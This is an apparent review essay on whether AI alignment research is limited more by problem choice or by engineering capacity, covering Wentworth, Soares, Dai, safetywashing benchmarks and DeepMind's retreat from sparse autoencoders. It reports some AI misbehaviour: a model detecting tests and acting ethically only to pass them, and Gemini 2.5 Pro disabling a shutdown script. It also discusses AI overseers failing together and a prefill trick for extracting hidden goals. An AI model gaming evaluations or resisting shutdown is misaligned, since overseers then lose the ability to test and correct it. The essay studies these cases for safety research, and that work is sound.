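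The two experts in this story sincerely disagree, and the executive sides with one because that expert's theory is more convenient, so no one has to lie. His staff then work on the problems that are important according to that theory. A researcher who joins them may be very good at choosing among those problems and never have occasion to ask whether the theory is right.

Wentworth offers no evidence for this beyond the hypothetical, although even the reviewer who gave him minus four points granted that people at AI companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth admires, replied with a parody in which a researcher called John must choose between engaging carefully with other people's work and dismissing it provocatively. John adopts dismissal as his official blogging strategy. The parody is unkind,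 but it is fair in showing that anyone can write a story like this about an opponent. Better evidence would be a company dropping a theory of alignment soon after it became inconvenient, when no one had learned anything that counted against it.

### Carol and the blank wall

Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation but not all of it, because he sees individual newcomers turn towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who is also working on ELK. She notices that if somebody tampers with the sensors badly enough, the damage becomes undetectable, so developers can no longer find the fault, fix it and try again. She briefly wonders whether a solution could avoid depending on accurate feedback from the sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. But within seconds she sees that she has nowhere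 to start, and by reflex she goes back to something easier.

He thinks the reasons come after the choice. Carol may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version would still be useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful. He sees little point in arguing with any particular reason, since she will soon find another.

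That makes the theory very hard to check. Any answer Carol gives fits it, including answers that may be true, and simplifying a problem to get started is ordinary scientific practice. One of the LessWrong reviews called this kind of claim "armchair psychologizing" about the mental defects of one's opponents. Carol's work over several years would be better evidence than her answers. If she assumes honest sensors in the spring and spends the autumn trying to do without the assumption, she was simplifying, but if she still relies on it four papers later and no longer mentions it, Wentworth's description becomes more plausible.

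The closest thing to an experiment in his essay is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. He says participants apparently repeated Carol's first excuse very reliably, adding an assumption and then insisting that the level was impossible without it. They could find out that they were wrong because each level has a solution, whereas nobody knows whether Carol's assumption is avoidable in ELK.

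The rest of the evidence is people's impressions of their colleagues, and these conflict. One commenter asked whether researchers really flinch from hard problems, given that they earn respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that they certainly do, and that five years earlier people used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. The first commenter answered that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked promising for the main problem. A third person, who had met between 100 and 200 safety researchers in two years, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work. None of them had anything like a random sample, and they may have judged similar research by different standards.

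Wentworth says that when he explains to researchers why their direction is insufficient, they usually reply that the work is valuable anyway, perhaps as one part of a larger solution, rather than deny the difficulty. He thinks designing such a part is much harder than it sounds, because it would have to fit a larger solution that nobody has designed yet.

### The case that the easy problems are the wrong ones

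Showing that Bob is wasting his time takes an argument about the research itself, which none of these mechanisms provides. Wentworth recommends two such arguments, one of them by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of theoretical alignment work. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares 2022) starts from an event he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will begin to extend rapidly to areas far outside its training, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it won't. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, and it gave them desires that generally had that result until they became clever enough to invent birth control.

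Soares then goes through about a dozen research plans, mostly as imaginary dialogues, and asks whether each would help developers keep a system pursuing their goals through such a change. He sees two main difficulties for ELK. The system's new abilities may not come from its training, just as most human technology came from accumulated culture, not genes, so developers may have no training step at which to correct it. The system may also invent concepts that the second system, trained to read it, can't interpret. If the second system becomes capable enough to keep up, developers must find a way to make it honest too.

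Soares does not require a plan to be likely to succeed. Wentworth's agenda, for example, is based on the idea that very different minds will tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. Soares doubts that this is true in the way the agenda needs, but he counts the agenda as a real attempt because success would solve a big part of the problem. In the dialogue Soares imagines, Wentworth then says he is mostly working on something else. Soares says he would start to feel hopeful if 200 people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas like this, even if he doubted every one. If each had a 1% chance of success and they were fully independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would succeed. But in his view, most of the hours worked in the field don't go toward trying to solve the problems he expects to be fatal. He calls the likely outcome "death by problem not assailed",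 and thinks the problem is only normally hard.

How persuasive this charge is depends heavily on whether one expects a sharp left turn. Someone who expects AI abilities to grow gradually, with a chance to correct each step, can reasonably think that work on today's models will carry over to later ones. The two sides can't easily settle this by waiting, because Soares says his view does not predict much more warning than people already have. He wrote most of the dialogues without consulting the people in them, and says he is probably misrepresenting some of their plans. A defender of ELK complained that his objections were too vague to explain why the problem is hard, but accepted that Soares could reasonably make the same complaint about the hoped-for solutions.

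Wentworth also recommends his own series of essays on why people can't just do various apparently simple things. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) responds to Carol's hope that near-term AI systems will solve the hard problems. It begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI system to solve alignment will be in the client's position.

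Wentworth's example is a developer who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces whatever text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines its internal activity and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss decides to trust the answer, and none of them notices that it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. They can't learn from the mistake by trial and error because they don't know they made one. The example suits the raw text predictors of a few years ago better than current assistants, but Wentworth said at the time that he expected the real failures to be subtler. He advises people who hope to hand alignment over to AI to first learn as much as they can about the difficult parts of alignment.

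A reviewer replied that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it, which is why people can get useful work out of experts who know more than they do. If that were false, somebody who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. I find this persuasive for work that comes with a proof or a decisive test, but less so for ELK, where the whole difficulty is that a false report can look as good as a true one. The reviewer did not think checking was enough by itself. A cautious organisation that moved one step at a time might gain something from outsourcing, but a reckless one would ask its AI for advice and get reckless plans.

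In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth attacks plans that rely on one AI system to keep another under control. He compares them to asking Godzilla to save Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that people can't recover from mistakes in such plans, because they use an AI overseer when they can't spot the relevant problems themselves. If the overseer misses something, they will miss it too.

An engineer at a data-storage company answered that his industry routinely builds reliable machines out of unreliable parts. He proposed an overseer that can only switch the other system off. If it fails, people are no worse off than without it, and they can add more safeguards of different kinds. Wentworth replied that storage engineers rely on a mature theory of errors, developed by Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming, and that alignment has nothing like it. He also expects AI overseers to fail together. Suppose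 ten overseers each miss a dangerous action 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times. But if there is a 5% chance that the action is of a kind no overseer can recognise, all ten will miss it at least 5% of the time, and adding more overseers won't reduce the rate below that.

Nobody in that exchange knew how closely the overseers' failures would match. An engineer could build ten overseers and measure this for known kinds of attack. Many people would call that streetlighting, but the results would be evidence on the point in dispute. Wentworth could still object that the failures that matter will come from systems nobody can test yet.

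### Physicists in a community of their own

Wentworth blames the field's recruitment. As he understands it, newcomers have come mainly through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. These clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who in his view don't know enough to start on the hard problems. He wants people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc. The degree itself doesn't matter to him, and he has only an undergraduate one. He values how much applied mathematics physicists know, because people usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles one they can already solve. He has tried training people instead, and concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study.

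The minus-four review says he is wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and figures that MATS supplied in the comments support this. Only about 20% of participants in roughly the last four programmes had been undergraduates. About half of those accepted were students of some kind, and the rest were working professionals. Student safety groups were the sixth-largest source of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. These figures undermine his account of where people come from, at least for one large programme. They are weaker evidence about whether the recruits have the skills he wants, since a software engineer with ten years' experience may know no more physics than a student does.

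Other commenters doubted that physicists would do any better. Physicists can test a grand theory against experiments or astronomical observations, and they may find ways into hard problems partly because these tests show them when they are wrong. One person asked, about half a year after the ILIAD conference, whether anything had come out of it. Wentworth offers ILIAD as an example of people making progress. Another commenter thought the rare quality was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before a major result, and that the cleverness typical of physics postdocs mattered less.

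A physics doctoral student also wrote in, believing that AI was likely to kill everyone and wanting to help. They would happily have worked as an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions, but their only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded to them like a good way to end up doing streetlight research. People who replied disagreed about whether MATS would be a useful introduction or would use up the motivation needed for real work. If Wentworth is right about whom the field needs, the field had no obvious place for this student.

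He also wants the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encourage each other to work on core problems. Alignment has some experience of such separation at MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist MIRI used to support, credits it with pioneering research on the foundations of agency, but says it was something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research by others. A separate community protects its members from the pull of easy results, but it also makes outsiders less likely to notice their mistakes, which is a serious drawback for researchers who already get little feedback on their choice of problem.

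Even people who accept the charge of streetlighting disagree about what to do instead. TsviBT (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, draws on about ten years of trying to solve those problems. He admits his advice is neither consensus nor backed by evidence, and he thinks stopping research on more capable AI matters more. Like Wentworth, he says most of what people call alignment research isn't. But he warns against sticking to "nice, empirical, mathematical things", which include many of a physicist's tools. He thinks minds are too large and strange to study that way, and that anyone who tries will also be streetlighting.

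TsviBT compares the task to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like making better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone, which might lead to telescopes much later. Most research on the foundations of agency, the kind Wentworth tends to favour, is like mathematicians playing around. It could produce something like calculus, which a rocket programme would need, but it would take a very long time. He thinks there is probably a better approach, but says that neither he nor anyone he knows of has found it.

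He advises inventing a complete design for a safe and useful AGI, then finding the fundamental reason why it fails, and doing this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would. He wants beginners to use whole designs because people who work on components can easily keep moving the hard part into whichever component they aren't looking at. He says researchers can't look up the important questions because no list of them exists. He also warns that the most important problems tend to be illegible, in Wei Dai's sense that decision-makers are likely to overlook them, so people who work on them will find less funding, fewer jobs and fewer mentors. He would rather somebody decided against working on them for these reasons than took a related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard parts.

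A more favourable LessWrong reviewer, who gave Wentworth's essay plus four points, liked its account of recruitment and of the flinch but rejected the underlying assumption that good researchers must face the whole problem and try to solve it. The reviewer thinks researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity towards a deep scientific understanding of AI systems, without planning a route from there to a solution. This would excuse many of the people Wentworth accuses, but it would not make research taste less necessary, because the reviewer recommends following curiosity and taste only "if those are well-developed enough".

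## Well-executed work on the wrong problem

Careful work can fail to help in two ways. It can answer a question that doesn't matter, like the hypothetical test suite for polite refusals, which would take five engineers a year and change nothing else. It can also do harm, as when a team fixes a real fault in an AI system and the system is then released sooner, before anyone has fixed its other faults. Pointless projects only waste engineers' time, but if harmful projects are common, the field could gain by having fewer people working on them.

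### When a solved problem brings the danger closer

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency who has written about AI safety for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that a lot of safety work may do this kind of harm. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see that it is unsolved, which makes them unlikely to release a system or let others release it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as crucially important issues that almost nobody is paying attention to.

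Dai gives no figures, but a hypothetical timetable shows the effect. Suppose a company will release a very powerful system as soon as researchers have solved the legible problems, which will take five years. The illegible problems will take eight, so people will live with the system for three years before those are solved. If excellent engineers join the field and cut the work on legible problems to four years, the company will release the system a year earlier and that three-year period will grow to four, even though the engineers did their job well.

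If they had worked on the illegible problems instead, and cut those from eight years to seven, the exposed period would have shrunk to two years. If somebody had convinced the company's leaders that the illegible problems were real, the leaders would have waited until year eight and there would have been no exposed period. This is why Dai says that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. He ranks this above looking for a solution directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

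His argument also has an awkward consequence for successful researchers. Suppose a team spends three years on a problem that executives have never heard of and gets them to take it seriously. If other illegible problems remain, the team should then move to one of those, even though it now has a reputation, funding and a codebase for the first.

Dai's examples of legible problems are AI systems that help terrorists build biological weapons or openly express a desire to exterminate humanity. He was reluctant to name illegible ones, since readers who couldn't see why a problem mattered would conclude that it didn't. He later listed his candidates in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. For example, the power AI gives people could corrupt their values, and AI systems could manipulate people without anyone intending it. AI systems may also be bad at philosophy, which Dai thinks they will need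 to be good at to help with safety research. He felt some hopelessness about getting all of these across. He suggests it might work better to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see.

### Would leaders really wait?

The timetable depends on the company waiting to release its system until the legible problems are solved. One of Dai's commenters doubted that it would wait, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after that company's chatbot, Grok, started calling itself MechaHitler. Others expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

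Suppose the company releases its system in year three whatever happens. The illegible problems then leave people exposed for five years, however fast engineers solve the legible ones. Solving the legible problems in year four instead of year five still does some good, because it cuts people's exposure to them from two years to one. If a year of exposure to either kind of problem is equally bad, speeding up legible work does harm on average only when leaders are more likely than not to wait for that work before releasing the system. If a year of exposure to the legible problems is twice as bad as a year of exposure to the illegible ones, the chance that leaders wait has to be above two thirds.

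Dai answered that his critics could replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment" and the argument would still go through. It would, but it would cover much less of the field, because it would apply only to problems whose solution changes a release date. This matters even for his own example. He had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic. A commenter replied that Carlsmith would be working on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and that the company was extremely unlikely to delay a system because this document was poor, so without him it would release the same system on the same day with a worse document.

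Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Dai acknowledges. When executives partly understand a problem, work on a solution may help them understand the rest. Problems also tend to become easier to work on as they become more legible, because researchers can experiment on real examples. Someone who abandoned a problem at that point might be leaving at the worst time. Dai mentions Paul Christiano's related argument that researchers sometimes need to solve a legible problem in current models before they can make progress on a less legible one in future models. He would ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

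Wentworth liked the conclusion better than the argument for it. He was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will react badly. His own complaint was that progress on legible problems often directly makes the illegible ones worse, and his central example was training from human feedback.

(The thread also contains remarks under the names of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. They come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made up a discussion when somebody asked it to comment on the thread. The person who posted the output introduced it as a hallucination, so it is no evidence of what either man thinks.)

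If Dai is right, choosing a problem well requires guessing how executives and officials will respond to a solution, and researchers don't learn to do that by running experiments. This strengthens the case that people who choose problems well are rare. It does less to show that engineers are plentiful, because making a problem legible can take a lot of engineering. For example, a demonstration that the model a company plans to release next month behaves well only when it detects a test is harder for an executive to ignore than ten essays arguing that models might do this.

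### Safety scores that improve by themselves

A milder kind of waste is to work on a problem that ordinary progress in AI would have solved anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for signs of this in safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to report progress. They first gave many language models ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the others, so they could use a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

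Scores on several safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict ordinary moral judgements. Other benchmarks had a weak or negative correlation with capability. For example, more capable models contained more information about how to make dangerous weapons, so they scored as less safe on that measure. Ren and colleagues adopted the existing AI safety term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They recommended that researchers check a new benchmark's correlation with capability before relying on it.

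A high correlation suggests that an extra safety researcher should work on something else, since AI companies will raise that score in the course of their normal business. The property can still be important, because a model that makes fewer false statements is better for its users, whatever the cause. Anyone with the scores can calculate a correlation, so outsiders can easily check problem selection without much taste.

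In 2025, Anthropic met a stranger version of the problem. When the company ran its alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the model had simply become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested, and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate went up to about 8%. (The direction might also have included something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but thinks researchers need to check for it.)

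Checking whether test scores correlated with capability might have warned Anthropic that something was wrong, but it could not have fixed the test. Lindsey's team needed to know how to manipulate a model's internal activity. Their result is also close to what Dai recommends, because it made a problem visible to executives where the test had given a reassuring zero.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

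Lindsey's team needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find their steering direction. The DeepMind team found this striking because they would once have expected such steering to be easier with sparse autoencoders, a much more elaborate tool that interpretability researchers had spent years on.

The tool addresses a real difficulty. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers would like each number to stand for one concept, but models seem to pack in many more concepts than they have numbers, so a single number may respond to legal language, Korean and the colour red. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to unpack them. It works like this:

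1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. In the smallest version of Google's Gemma 2, this gives 2,304 numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. An encoder turns these into a much longer list of feature values, perhaps 16,384 of them, and sets the negative ones to zero.
3. A decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to rebuild the original 2,304 numbers.
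4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to keep two things small: the error in the rebuilt numbers, and the total of the feature values. Penalising the total pushes most features to zero, which is what makes the autoencoder sparse.
5. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and try to give it a name.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σf, where x is the list of activations, f the feature values and x̂ the reconstructed list. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Researchers hoped to read any activation from any model as a short list of concepts, which would have made much other interpretability work easier.

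### What DeepMind built

In the basic design, the autoencoder understates a feature even when it has identified it correctly, because the penalty applies to large values as well as unnecessary ones. For example, if a feature's correct value is 10 and λ is 2, the autoencoder minimises (10 − f)² + 2f by setting f to 9.

DeepMind researchers published two solutions in 2024. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, separated the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of how active it is, and penalized only the decision. This version needed about half as many active features to rebuild the activations equally well. A few months later, *Jumping Ahead* replaced it with a simpler rule called JumpReLU, which sets a feature's value to 0 if it falls below a threshold learned in training and otherwise leaves it unchanged.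 With a threshold of 3, a value of 10 stays at 10 and a value of 2 becomes 0.

The team then used JumpReLU on a much larger scale in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). DeepMind freely released more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting all the variants. They covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest, and had from about 16,000 to about a million features each. Few academic groups could have done this, because training took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly the contents of 20,000 one-terabyte hard drives.

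Each new version of the autoencoder rebuilt activations more accurately for a given number of active features, which was progress by the standards researchers were using. But Google DeepMind now says it was unclear what that measure meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was never realistic. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what a researcher could do with an autoencoder whose error was 10% lower. The team says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many people into this work, it learned little about whether the original hope was justified.

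### The tests of March 2025

The team eventually tested its autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user requests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Such a detector is most useful if it still works on requests unlike its training data, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

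The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to help here. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations and might pick up on an incidental property of the training examples, such as their length. They thought a probe limited to a few readable features would have to rely on something closer to the concept of harm.

They were wrong. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the probes built on autoencoder features did clearly worse. The original autoencoders had learned from general text, so the researchers trained new ones on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. The ordinary probe also took far less compute.

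Other researchers got similar results on a wider range of tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, and made the job harder by using little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. Google DeepMind also mentions poor results on making models forget specific knowledge. As a partial exception, autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse when the data was entirely in English.

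The tools are good at finding things that nobody was looking for, though the team had expected a different use. Two junior researchers studying why models make up facts found features that were active when the model recognised a person or place. Increasing or decreasing these features could make a model invent answers about unfamiliar things, or answer easy questions with "I don't know". Other groups have used autoencoders or related tools to extract a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, and to show a model planning ahead. DeepMind concluded that autoencoders help when researchers don't know what to look for, but that when they do know, it is better to build a dataset about it. In March 2025 it gave research on them lower priority, because it thought their usefulness didn't justify how much the field was spending on them.

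### Proxy tasks and simple methods

By December 2025, the team had also given up its larger ambition of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Each project now needs what the team calls a North Star, which is an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well. It also needs a proxy task that researchers can use to measure progress towards that goal on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to find hidden goals in future systems, one group can train a model to have a secret goal, and a second group that hasn't been told the goal can try to find it.

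The team tests a proxy by asking whether success on it would make a researcher more confident of having made progress towards the North Star. Lower reconstruction error fails this test because no one could say which goal it advanced.

It also tells researchers to try the simplest methods first. Its own example is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems, and was told that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the script that would have shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers began by reading the reasoning that the model had written out, and it appeared to be confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took priority, and the model complied every time. They stopped there, without ever examining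 its internal activity. (In later tests by another group, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted.)

Rules for choosing and dropping projects partly make up for a shortage of research taste. Google DeepMind says that projects driven by curiosity need more taste than projects driven by a proxy task, and advises people whose explorations keep coming to nothing to switch to proxy tasks. It advises those who do explore to aim to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, then look for a proxy task that confirms their findings, and drop the project if there isn't one. A researcher with mediocre judgement who follows this advice will still choose some bad projects, but will lose about two weeks on each instead of a year.

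The DeepMind team makes an exception for Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic often works the other way round. The group's work on Sonnet 4.5 began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. In another project, the group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and only later found measurable uses for the answer. Lindsey thinks proxy tasks are useful as a final check but don't help much along the way. The DeepMind team credits his group's success partly to great research taste and partly to access to new models that hardly anyone has studied, and warns that most readers have neither.

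### Was the problem badly chosen?

The story seems at first to strongly support the view that problem selection is the bottleneck. Some of the best engineers in the field spent a year or more improving a tool by a measure that turned out to mean little, and then a method that needed far fewer resources beat it. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, takes roughly this view. He commented that he had been sceptical of this kind of interpretability for years, had left it out of his own list of open problems in machine-learning safety, and thought the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". In 2023 he also co-authored an alternative, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues), which proposed reading and steering models with simple directions in their activity, much as Lindsey's team later did.

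Hendrycks blames the community's "genius worship culture", and names Chris Olah as the genius. This complicates the idea that a field short of research taste should listen sooner to the people who have it. Olah has thought about research taste more carefully than almost anyone in alignment, yet on Hendrycks's account this culture led many people to follow him into an unproductive area. But a sceptic who is right about one research programme may have been wrong about several others.

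DeepMind explains it differently, saying that it made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if it had measured its work with proxy tasks. On this account, it was reasonable to ask whether sparse autoencoders could make models readable, but DeepMind spent too long improving them before testing them. That is a failure of taste in Neel Nanda's broad sense, but it may not be one in the narrow sense of choosing the wrong problem.

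It may also be that nobody could have known without building the tools. If somebody had run the harmful-intent test on a crude autoencoder in 2023 and got a bad result, supporters could fairly have blamed the autoencoder, since retraining on chat data closed half the gap even in 2025. Outside researchers also relied on the engineering, since Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders from Gemma Scope to check the team's conclusion. But this justifies only part of the investment. A linear probe takes very little time to train, and the team could have compared one with each new autoencoder. If the gap had persisted from one version to the next, the team might have stopped well before it had filled 20 pebibytes.

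Finally, the verdict may be premature. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to the pivot within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks efforts to fully understand neural networks are going much better than the news from DeepMind suggests, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how models compute. His own group has trained small language models in which most of the connections are zero, so that the part responsible for a given behaviour is small enough for a person to follow. DeepMind sees no sign that such work is becoming cheap enough to use on the most advanced models. It says the ambitious approach should be one bet among several and that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere, but it does not claim to have shown that the approach must fail.

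That last claim is about the bottleneck, and it can be true even if Gao is right about the science. The negative results have limited bearing on it because they show that autoencoders are worse than probes at detecting something researchers have already defined, whereas the original hope was to understand what a model is doing when nobody knows what to define.

### Proxy tasks as a new streetlight

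DeepMind's remedy is open to the same criticism that Wentworth makes of the rest of the field. Proxy tasks are designed to let researchers see whether they are making progress, and a two-week limit favours questions that can be answered quickly. One commenter cheerfully summed up the advice as looking for lost keys under the lamp post first, because that is where one will find them fastest if they happen to be there. Wentworth describes a selection effect in which visible results keep people in the field. Funders can easily count successes on proxy tasks, so this effect would favour work on them at least as strongly as it favoured papers about autoencoders.

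Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to the whole style of reasoning. He doubts that scientists can explain in advance how their most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest, incremental work. Ngo also wants alignment research that would let people know beforehand that a system is safe, and he thinks that relying on a collection of partial methods means relying on luck. Shah expects those methods to reduce the risk substantially on average, even though any one of them might fail.

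The DeepMind post partly concedes this objection. It says that undirected exploration might well produce the most important insights and that some fraction of the field should pursue it, though members of the team disagree about how much of it to do. It argues only that too many interpretability researchers already work this way, because they enjoy it. If that is right, directed work is currently less crowded, at least within interpretability.

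The team also warns that success on a proxy may not mean progress toward the goal. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". This detector would do perfectly on a test made up of explicit admissions but fail on a model that deceives people strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such differences, test on other data, and replace the proxy when it stops tracking the goal. It doesn't say how they would find out that the proxy had failed if the goal concerns systems that don't exist yet.

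A disagreement in the comments shows how hard this can be. A simple way to get a model to reveal a secret is to start its answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. This works surprisingly well on today's models. A commenter suspected that it works because they don't recognise the trick, and expected that more capable models would. The commenter proposed training a model to recognise it and then comparing the trick with methods that examine the model's internal activity, which might reverse the ranking. DeepMind's side replied that such artificial models are good for testing one narrow prediction, but that findings from real models are more likely to carry over. Neither side could test which kind of model is the better proxy for a future system.

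So a proxy task doesn't remove the need for judgement about what matters. Somebody still has to decide whether catching today's models in a lie is evidence about tomorrow's models, and that takes much the same ability as choosing a problem. But fewer people need this ability. Once someone with good judgement has picked the proxy, many engineers can compete to do well on it, and everyone can see which ones succeeded. If the proxy is badly chosen, as reconstruction error was, they will all make the same mistake.

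Some problems have no good proxy yet. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and researchers would then need a way to detect deception they can't read. Google DeepMind considers this problem extremely important, but doesn't know what such models will look like and thinks it is usually best to wait until there are some to study. Waiting is sensible if the first such models are weak enough to experiment on safely. Someone who expects a sharp left turn, as Soares does, has no reason to assume they will be.

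## The opposing case: engineers and implementers are scarce

Once someone has picked a good problem and a way to measure progress on it, people still have to do the work, and some of the organisations doing it have said for years that they can't find enough engineers. In November 2021, Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that the company would always have liked more researchers and operations staff, but that the bottleneck on its safety work was a shortage of great engineers. Several other safety organisations had told him they felt the same.

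### Why large models needed engineers

Jones traced the shortage to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Before then, he said, people in AI safety could only predict what might go wrong with advanced systems and how to fix it. GPT-3 was limited in many ways, but it did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Some of the problems they expected in later systems might already be present in it, so they could now run experiments.

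The size of such models makes those experiments hard to build. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each they take up 350 gigabytes, and a top graphics processor of 2021 had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needed at least five processors just to load the model. Training it by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also has to store how each one is changing. That comes to 2.8 terabytes, or at least 35 processors. Somebody has to write code that divides the model among the processors, synchronizes them and recovers the run when one fails. A student can test a new training method on a small network in an afternoon, but testing it on a model this large requires all that code. Jones said such projects involved hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code, and that few people in AI safety had learned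 to deal with them.

He rejected the idea that a researcher builds a prototype and hands it to an engineer to tidy up, because the prototype itself now took serious engineering. Anthropic had no hard distinction between the two jobs. Some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves and testing variations on a model's design, and one of its purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a protocol that programs use to call each other. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers.

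These examples make engineering look more important, but an engineer who spends weeks deciding which variation to try next is also exercising taste in Neel Nanda's broad sense. Jones had two tests for people he met. They should be able to add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work, and they should have nuanced, well-thought-out views about AI and the future. Far fewer people can pass both tests than pass the first.

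Jones wrote that all of Anthropic's engineers had been great software engineers before they joined AI safety. This supports the claim that organisations can hire engineers from a large outside market, but evidently too few were coming from it. Jones was recruiting at the time, and he was writing years before coding agents began to do much of the work he described.

### A hundred constraints on one model

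Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, gave a more recent version of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025. Shah said his team has a lot of ideas and knows what it needs to do, and that the hard part is getting those ideas into Gemini, Google's main AI model.

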